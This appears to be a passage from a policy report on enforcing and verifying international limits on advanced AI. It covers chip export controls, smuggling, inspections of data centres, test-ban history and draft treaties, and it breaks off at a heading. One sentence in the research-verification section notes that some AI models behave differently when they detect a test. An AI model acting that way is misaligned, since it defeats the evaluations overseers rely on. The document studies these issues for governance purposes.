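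The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund has since approved billions of dollars of projects. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its Executive Committee. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

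By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. It is hard to say how much its trade ban contributed, because few companies made CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Those substitutes let states give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, but a state that gave up advanced AI would have no substitute for it.

### Responding to violations of the Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report how much they produce of ozone-depleting chemicals and license imports and exports of them, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. If the figures suggest a violation, another party or the Protocol's secretariat can raise the case, and a state can also report itself. An Implementation Committee of ten parties looks for a friendly solution and makes recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, where no state has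 a veto, then decides. It can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals with other parties.

In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline at the start of 1996. Over Russia's objection, the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol limited its CFC exports largely to other former Soviet republics and tied international funding to its progress. Russia closed its last CFC plants in December 2000, almost five years late, with money from foreign donors. A treaty body had penalised a permanent member of the Security Council, which could not use its veto there. But Russia had little at stake, because it earned little from CFC exports and wanted the funding.

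The Protocol's reporting system did not detect a later and larger violation. Every party should have stopped producing CFC-11, used mostly to make insulating foam, by 2010. CFC-11 breaks down in the atmosphere at a known rate of about 2% a year, so scientists can estimate emissions from how fast its concentration falls. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline in its concentration had slowed by about half since 2012. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and thought that eastern Asia was the likely source.

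That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. China inspected its foam industry and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance.

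It took about six years to expose the illegal CFC-11 production in China and little more than another year to stop most of it. The Chinese government could act quickly because the producers were private companies breaking its laws. It would have had much less reason to cooperate if it had ordered the production itself. The detection method also has no close equivalent for AI. CFC-11 spreads around the world and anyone can sample the air for it, but an illegal training run releases nothing that a station in another country could collect.

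### Controls on AI chips

States have a better chance of stopping a forbidden training run by withholding the chips it needs than by using sanctions to change a government's mind. Pape calls the denial of specific critical goods a "strategic embargo" and leaves it out of his count of sanctions, because it aims to slow an adversary's military progress rather than change its mind. The success rates for sanctions are therefore a poor guide to chip controls, which can work even if the target never gives in.

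Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are the best-known chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain, but there are others. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. ASML's most advanced machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. If the governments of the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands acted together, they could stop almost all sales of advanced AI chips.

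In October 2022 the US began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips made abroad, as long as the maker uses American software or equipment. Nearly every advanced factory does, so US officials can regulate a sale by a Taiwanese manufacturer to a Chinese customer. The main test is a measure of speed:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

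The US export control threshold for the most powerful chips is a score of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. At first the US controlled only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections but almost the same computing power. The US dropped the connection-speed condition a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. An AI treaty that fixed a technical threshold would need a quick way to revise it, because manufacturers will design products to fall just below it.

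In 2023, the US also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The three governments acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. The group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so even a group of supplier states can give a veto to a state it may need to act against.

American policy has since changed several times. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The US was still licensing such sales in late 2026. Meanwhile, the Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, to help domestic manufacturers such as Huawei. A control that one government can lift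 in return for revenue is a weak basis for a treaty penalty, since a violator could hope to pay to have it lifted.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Smugglers buy chips through companies in places such as Malaysia and Singapore and send them on to China. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Its workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Deliberately breaking US export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

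Nobody knows how many chips get through. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but the later prosecutions make that hard to believe. If the central estimate is right and the chips were all as fast as an H100, they could carry out almost five 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. But they would first have to be brought together in a few data centres, and smuggled chips usually arrive in small batches for many different buyers.

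Huawei obtained far more computing power by deceiving the chip manufacturer TSMC. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI chips and found a component made by TSMC, which US rules forbade from supplying Huawei. Another Chinese company had placed the order. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these components. TSMC stopped supplying the other company once it learned of the problem, but Huawei already had the parts.

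Chinese companies also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing time in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The export rules have mostly allowed this because the chips never enter China. Supplier states could enforce a limit on training runs only if they also controlled who rents computing power.

### Could suppliers enforce an agreement that includes China?

If the US, China and the other main suppliers all joined an agreement to cap training runs, their export controls would be a strong and fast penalty against most other countries. A country that cannot make advanced chips would have to import them, and licensing officials could stop new shipments within days without waiting for the Security Council.

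However, a cut-off does not affect the chips a violator already has. A country with a million H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Suppliers would have to act before the violation, by limiting how many chips each country could build up or selling them only to data centres that inspectors could visit.

China would be unlikely to accept an arrangement in which its main rival both controlled its chip supply and decided whether it had broken the rules. It might accept one that gave it more than it has now. Suppliers could promise to sell chips to every party that admitted inspectors, and to cut off a party only after a non-compliance finding by a body in which China had a vote but no veto. The Multilateral Fund similarly offered China something it wanted in return for a limit. China could also withhold its own exports. In October 2025 it announced wide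 export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met. If each side depended on the other's exports, each could punish a violation, although either could also use the threat in unrelated disputes.

China's dependence on foreign suppliers will probably decline. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, already makes AI chips for Huawei with older foreign machines. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. An agreement meant to last would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as foreign ones.

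The controls would be weakest against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but both rely on the US for their defence. American companies also own more AI chips than anyone else and design most new ones. Taiwan's legal position is also a problem, because China treats it as a province and keeps it out of the UN. A separate body could admit Taiwan under another name, as the World Trade Organization did in 2002 when it accepted the island as a "separate customs territory", but this would be much harder for a UN agency.

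### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making trade depend on how well each country regulates its AI companies. A new International AI Organization would agree on minimum standards and certify the countries that meet them. National regulators would license large AI models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The Organization would check that a country had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. Members would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods from them that rely on AI.

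Trager and colleagues give the example of licensing training runs above 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. About 290 H100s can complete a run of that size in 100 days, so the rule would now cover many ordinary companies, but the proposal allows the threshold to change as methods improve.

Enforcement usually suffers because punishing a violator burdens the states that do it, and each would rather leave it to others. Trager and his co-authors would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. If France kept buying AI services from an uncertified country, it would risk losing its own certificate. Punishing a violator would then be the default, and states would have to organise to avoid doing so. But the threat depends on the size of the certified market, and Trager's team concedes that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that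 weakened or ended the agreement.

They also cite a 2022 review of treaties as evidence that agreements with a trade component are more likely to work, but the review supports this claim less than they suggest. It found that treaties about trade and finance achieved their aims while most others did not, and that enforcement provisions might improve the others. It did not show that adding a trade penalty to a security treaty makes the treaty effective.

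### The aviation and money-laundering models

The proposal draws on civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Each country, not ICAO, decides whether to admit another's airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the US but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Mexico wanted to add flights and could regain the right to do so by fixing specific faults, which is much easier to achieve than persuading a government to give up a weapon.

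Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, decide more of the penalty together. Its reviewers examine a country's laws and score the country on 11 practical results. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Banks then check customers from listed countries more closely. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The FATF has this effect without a treaty or the power to impose fines.

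But the FATF's members decide by consensus, and it has been lenient with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. In 2016 its reviewers gave the US the lowest grade for failing to identify the real owners of companies, yet the US never appeared on the grey list. An AI body that copied the FATF would need a different voting rule. Otherwise powerful states could block action against themselves, as they can in the Security Council, even though none would have a formal veto.

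| | Aviation | Money laundering | Trager and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the fault | ICAO and national authorities | FATF reviewers | The International AI Organization |
| Who decides on the response | Each country | FATF members by consensus, then each country | Each country's trade law, as a condition of certification |
| Who carries it out | Aviation authorities | Mostly banks | Customs and export licensing officials |

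Certification would be weaker for AI than for aviation or banking. An airline has to land at foreign airports and a bank has to deal with foreign banks, so other countries can shut them out. A laboratory that builds a superintelligence may not need to export anything, because its owners could use it at home for research, weapons or hacking. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Certification would suit rules on commercial products better than a ban on superintelligence, although restrictions on chip exports could still slow a secret project.

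Trager and colleagues also recognise that the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation or civilian nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would give the US and China a reason to take part without giving either a veto. They leave open whether the body should belong to the UN.

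### Companies and individual criminal liability

Most of the people who would break an AI agreement work for private companies. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review, even when they concern chemical weapons. The chemical weapons treaty doesn't cover those evaluations, but treaties can reach private companies. The OPCW regularly inspects private chemical plants because its members have passed laws that require the owners to let inspectors in. An AI treaty could rely on similar national laws.

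A company might still move its work to a country with weaker rules and sell the results elsewhere. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" and suggests borrowing from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The ICC takes a case only when the states concerned are unwilling or unable to pursue it properly, a principle called complementarity. An AI treaty could likewise leave most cases to national authorities and send the rest to an international body. The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, also obliges members to hand over suspects and evidence. Pearce thinks this could help when the data centre, the developers and the parent company are in different countries.

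Prosecuting individuals could deter some people whom sanctions would not. An executive who orders an illegal training run may not care whether the country loses 2% of its income, but would probably care about going to prison. Prosecution also spares the rest of the population the harm that sanctions cause.

Pearce acknowledges that the ICC can try only people, while the main offenders under an AI treaty are likely to be companies. The crimes it tries are also much graver than exceeding a limit on computing power, and he thinks states are unlikely to give an international criminal court jurisdiction over AI development. He suggests penalties for companies instead, like those in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. For the largest developers, 7% of turnover could be billions of euros.

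The ICC also has trouble with powerful states. The US, China and Russia are not members. The Court can normally prosecute their citizens only for crimes committed in a member's territory, unless the Security Council refers the case, and any of the three can veto a referral. The Court also has no police of its own. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. When he visited Mongolia in September 2024, Mongolia did not arrest him, although it was obliged to as a member.

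A treaty could require each party to criminalize violations and to prosecute or extradite any suspects found in its territory, which would avoid the need for a new court. States have already accepted such a duty for hijacking and torture. An executive who broke the rules would then risk arrest on any trip to a member state. But a government that had ordered a prohibited training run would not prosecute the people who carried it out, and it could tell them not to travel abroad.

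## Verifying limits on AI chips, training and research

A court trying an executive for an illegal training run would need evidence that the run took place, and so would a council deciding whether to cut off a country's chips. Inspectors could gather much of this evidence at data centres that states declare, although some of the best methods still need years of development. They would have far more trouble with hidden sites and with research that needs only a few chips.

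*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to establish that operators ran the jobs they declared, that those jobs were allowed, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the state has no large stock of hidden chips. A violator will target the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that one. The paper covers activities that occupy thousands of chips for months and excludes much smaller ones.

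### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose a state joins an agreement that caps the size of training runs, and declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. The operator says the chips are used only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

Inspectors start by comparing the chips' serial numbers with a national register. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If the operator had removed 100 of 10,000 chips, checking 300 register entries would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Cameras and guarded exits show whether chips leave between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that states could set up such registers and counts in less than a year. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian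 group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A count exposes missing or substituted chips, but the chips that are present may still be running forbidden jobs.

Power meters give some idea of what the chips are doing. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, so inspectors would notice if chips the operator called idle were busy. Telling training from inference is harder. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could disguise a training run, for instance by accepting a 20% loss of speed to make it look like inference. They suggest that inspectors read the operator's code once while recording the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that the pattern stays the same.

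Limits on the network connecting the chips look more promising. During training, chips constantly send one another large sets of corrections to the model's settings, whereas answering questions in text needs little communication. Scher and Thiergart would let groups of chips (128, for example) communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. But the limit would hamper permitted work with images and video, and it would fail if someone found a way to train large models with much less communication.

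The operator also has to declare each job, including its code, its data and the chips and hours it used. To detect later changes to these records, inspectors can ask for a cryptographic commitment to each file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. The operator hands over the strings immediately but keeps the files. If the operator then changes a file, it no longer matches its string. This method can't detect records that were false from the start.

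To find false records, inspectors can pick parts of the declared work at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust. For a training run, they start from one of the copies of the model that the operator saved along the way, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The results may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the total. For inference, Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to an exact match and think that engineers can remove all of them. They are less confident about deliberate fakes. An operator might construct records that pass the test without having done the work, and researchers have only partial defences against this.

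Re-running a declared job does not reveal an undeclared one. For that, inspectors need to account for the chips' time:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours that the checks confirm

A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checks leave 3% of those hours unexplained, the remaining 216,000 are enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of an H100's peak speed. The operator would need about 27 years to hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP in the unexplained hours, but little more than three months to hide one of 10^24. A state with a hundred such data centres could hide the larger run in about three months if it could combine the unexplained hours from all of them.

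Chips that reported their own activity would leave a smaller margin. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of every job the chip runs. But the state under inspection owns the chips and can attack them in private, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

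Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. This would turn an inspection tool into a means of punishment that requires no vote in any council. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see every licence but not refuse any.

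Finally, inspectors can interview the staff separately and compare their answers. A secret training run at a large company would involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for one version of Gemini. Interviews can expose a trick that the instruments did not detect, because whoever installed it knows about it. They work less well against a small group that the state has chosen and coached, and they will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the staff's work.

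### What three reports consider ready

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes a worst case. In its scenario, developers can train a large model across many small data centres, training methods improve rapidly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, which the treaty also covers.

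| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed violator | A state determined to hide large-scale activity | A leading power willing to spend billions on evasion | A state that can spread training over small sites |
| Usable soon | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Chip registers, physical counts and satellite images | Agreements to pool resources, but not rules on what data centres compute |
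| Needs development | Secure chips, network monitors and sensors | Chips that prove their location (2 to 4 years) | Rules on what data centres compute (within five years, given serious effort) |
| Main protection for secrets | Automated tests that release very little information | Network limits that require no access to code | A neutral data centre that neither side controls alone |

The reports disagree most about how far verification can rely on evidence from people. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and the other three are secure chips, network monitors and sensors. Harack and colleagues think that evidence from people is too unreliable to support an agreement alone. This disagreement affects what states could agree on today, because the methods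 that rely on people need the least new technology.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement than Harack's Oxford team is. They think states could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. But they assume strong political will, comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, whereas Harack's team wants methods that would work even when states guard their military sites. Scher and Thiergart's approach seems feasible with that much political will, but otherwise the Oxford timetable is the safer guide. That timetable depends on an effort that governments would have to start well before they reached an agreement.

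The reports broadly agree on methods, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some people worked on more than one of them. Scher helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the RAND paper. None of the reports describes a test of a complete system against a government trying to defeat it.

### Protecting secrets

Letting an inspector copy a model at a data centre would mean handing over the model itself. The data centre may also hold customers' records or military plans. The neutral data centre described in the Oxford report, which nobody has yet built, would keep such material from the inspectors. Both sides would build and guard it. The state would bring its files and the inspectors would bring their tests. The centre's computers would check that the files matched the commitments made earlier, run the tests and release only the results.

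Even very short answers can reveal a lot over time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. An adversary could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and analyse them again years later with better AI. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a state that worries about spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance, and other states demand more access in response. The worry about spying is reasonable, because the United States used UNSCOM's monitoring work to listen to Iraq's military.

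AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies and read their messages, code and records of computer use. With that access, inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without human direction, without needing new technology. The commentary accepts that the companies would lose secrets but argues that the loss would be small because they already leak so badly.

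Leaks do happen, but a government that cannot stop theft may still refuse to hand over what has not been stolen. The commentary also compares its plan to the inspections in which Russians and Americans counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted covered warheads without seeing how they worked, whereas the proposed AI inspectors would read the designs. Full access might suit purely commercial laboratories during a crisis, but it is hard to imagine either government allowing it at a laboratory that also works for its armed forces.

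### Finding undeclared sites

These checks don't help if a state runs a forbidden job in a building unknown to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips instead. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared site. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of them. Inspectors would have to piece together their movements from sales records, declarations and visits. Harack and colleagues add that the best graphics chips for home computers are nearly as powerful as those in data centres. An agreement would have to track these too, or require manufacturers to limit what the chips can do.

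A small error in these records could hide enough chips for a large training run. If the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Broken chips and clerical mistakes would explain some of the gap, but the estimates of smuggling into China suggest that smuggling alone could account for a gap of this size.

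Those 100,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A single site of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. But the owner could split the chips among ten sites of 7 megawatts each, about as much as a mid-sized factory uses. Satellites can spot new construction, and unusual cooling equipment may suggest a data centre, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. They think searching for buildings could work if the agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

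A state could also put a data centre underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build one under the sea, so hiding it from satellites would mean involving people who might talk. Exiles and defectors helped to expose the secret programmes in Iran and Iraq. Baker and colleagues recommend that employees regularly meet inspectors in person, to make it harder for a government to cut off anyone who wanted to speak. Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to go, but an informant may be mistaken or have a motive to lie. Inspectors would still need to reach the site before the owner moved the chips.

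### Verifying limits on research

AI research can be even harder to detect than a hidden data centre. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how states could check a ban on work that makes AI more capable. He cites a study which found that researchers had devised about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

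Scher lists 28 measures that might help, though he counts some as prevention rather than verification. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for detecting secret projects. He would pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers and, with a warrant from an international judge, search their computers. Scher estimates that between a few thousand and tens of thousands of people do work that matters for the most advanced AI, few enough for inspectors to know who they are.

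Declared AI companies could give inspectors more evidence. An AI system could read all new code and report only what looked like forbidden research, so the company would not have to show everything to a human inspector. Inspectors could also check every large training run for new methods. Scher considers this especially valuable because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. A secret team would therefore eventually want to test its ideas on thousands of chips, and inspectors at a monitored data centre would see the new method in the team's code. The team could avoid this only if it also had a large hidden data centre.

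Testing finished models could also reveal undeclared chips or methods. If a company reports no change in either but its model improves sharply, its declarations are probably incomplete. This would be a reason to investigate further, but it would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well enough. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

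Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce work on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a government that had decided to cheat. It also assumes that people do the research, whereas a government with a capable enough AI model and a hidden data centre could make progress with very few human witnesses. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use the same monitoring to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

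### The dispute over test-ban inspections

States have faced a similar choice before, between intrusive inspection and a narrower agreement. In October 1958 the US, the UK and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests. The three countries could detect most explosions in the air from a distance, but underground tests were harder to identify because they shook the earth much as small earthquakes do. Checking a suspicious tremor might therefore require an on-site inspection.

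The Soviet Union first wanted a veto over inspections on its territory. In early 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested instead that each side could demand a fixed number of inspections a year, which nobody could block. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the principle, but he regarded inspectors as spies and wanted very few visits. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the US asked for 20. In 1961 the Soviet Union proposed that three administrators run the inspection system, one from each bloc and one from a neutral country, and that they act only when all three agreed, which would in effect have restored the veto.

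By early 1963 the US had come down to seven inspections, while the Soviet Union still offered three. Daley explains that these figures reflected how much doubt each government was prepared to accept, not seismology. American opponents of a test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. The physics was sound, but nobody knew how practical the method was, so opponents could assume it was easy while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavern in secret.

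That August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests and therefore needed no inspectors. The US and the Soviet Union later carried out well over a thousand underground tests. Besides the gap between three and seven, the two sides had disagreed about what inspectors could do when they arrived, and Kennedy was not sure that the Senate would approve a full ban. But the need for inspections largely determined which tests the treaty covered.

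An AI agreement could have a similar gap. Outsiders can often see large data centres, as they could see tests in the atmosphere, but research on a few chips is harder to detect, like a test underground. Governments unwilling to let foreign inspectors search laboratories and question scientists might cap large training runs and leave research unrestricted. Developers could then keep improving their models within the cap, much as weapons designers kept testing underground.

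A quota would also be of limited use without good intelligence. Suppose a state has 100 suspicious buildings and one of them conceals a forbidden data centre. Seven random inspections have a 7% chance of finding it, and three have a 3% chance. If intelligence agencies can narrow the list to ten, the chances rise to 70% and 30%. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, has no quota, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve each inspection. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention needs no vote of approval.

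### False alarms and ambiguous evidence

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres a year, two of which are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of honest operators. On average it will flag about ten honest operators and two violators, so if penalties were based on this test alone, more than four out of five would fall on honest operators.

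With a second test of the same accuracy, about 94% of the data centres that failed both would be real violators, but only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons. A faulty cooling system, for example, might disturb both the power and temperature readings of an honest operator. So an odd power pattern together with a false entry in the job records would be much better evidence than two odd sensor readings.

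Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in steps. They would first ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely, then ask to see more of the code or data. In a serious case they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips while they investigated. This last step is partly a penalty. The more harm a step does, the more proof it could require. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so closing a centre with 10,000 of them for a week would cost roughly $3.4 million. A well-founded suspicion could justify that, especially if the alternative was to let a training run finish, but it would not justify cutting off a country's chip supply for years.

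A state may also refuse to provide the evidence. Baker and colleagues say that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a breach, much as the IAEA's Board can report a state when inspectors cannot verify its nuclear material. This rule would be fair for AI only if the state had a safe way to cooperate, such as the neutral data centre. Otherwise it would punish a government for protecting lawful military secrets.

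Proof that a forbidden run took place may not show who was responsible. A company might have rented the chips under a false description, with or without the knowledge of the data centre's owner or the government. Baker and colleagues would require both owners and governments to report violations they discover. Suspicion would then fall mainly on the customer if the violation was reported promptly, but an owner or government that kept quiet about a job occupying thousands of chips for months would probably be complicit.

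### Should inspectors declare violations?

Inspectors who only report facts are easier for states to accept, and they can stay out of arguments about punishment. IAEA inspectors broadly work this way. But governments can interpret the same facts differently, as the US and France did over Iraq in 2003. The OPCW's investigators go further and name the attacker, but they too leave member states to decide whether a country has complied.

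Inspectors who could declare violations themselves would act faster and leave governments less room to excuse an ally. But they would face heavy pressure before each decision, and a state that expected them to rule against it would have another reason to keep them out. A mistaken verdict would also do more damage than a mistaken measurement, because the inspectors would have to defend their own judgment when new evidence appeared.

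The best division of work between inspectors and member states probably depends on the kind of violation. An agreement could define some breaches precisely enough that identifying them requires no judgment, such as an undeclared site with more than a set number of chips, or a refusal to admit inspectors by a deadline. Inspectors could certify these breaches, and the certificate could trigger a pause or a fixed penalty unless the member states voted to stop it. Other cases require judgment, such as whether research was forbidden or whether a government knew what a company was doing. In those cases, inspectors could report what they found, how certain they were and which innocent explanations they had ruled out, and a body of member states would decide whether there was a violation.

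Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. He also wants monitoring during training, because evidence found after a developer has finished and copied a model comes too late to prevent anything. If a council took three months to consider the inspectors' report, the model would often be finished before the council ruled.

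## Draft agreements to stop superintelligence and the councils they create

A council that has to rule before a training run ends needs deadlines of hours or days. Two draft agreements from 2025, both by researchers at MIRI, set such deadlines. The drafts share most of their limits and much of their text, but their councils are very different. Under the September treaty, fifteen states decide by majority and none has a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which followed two months later, gives the decisions to the US and China, either of which can block the other.

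*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older draft, had no council. It proposed that states ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Governments would monitor developers at home and report suspected makers of highly dangerous systems to the Security Council. The parties would negotiate an international agency later and settle their disputes by consultation. Nobody would be responsible for determining that a state had violated the treaty, and a permanent member that broke it could veto the Security Council's response. The draft did require each government to rehearse halting a training run quickly, which would be a sensible addition to MIRI's drafts.

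### The September 2025 treaty

MIRI published its first draft treaty to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

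MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the further training a model gets after its first and usually largest round. People could keep using existing models but could not improve them much. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and submit their code. Smaller runs would need no permission.

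States would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. States would also have to ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods.

A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the system. It would have a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a technical staff. MIRI's *Article III* reserves five of the council's 15 seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. The conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms, spread across regions. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but choosing or dismissing the Director-General would take two thirds. In an emergency the Director-General could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days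 unless the council approved it.

The permanent members would keep their seats but lose their veto. Eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection, even against the US or China. The draft doesn't bar an accused member from voting on its own case, but that member could block an inspection only if seven others also withheld their support.

### How the agency would handle a suspected violation

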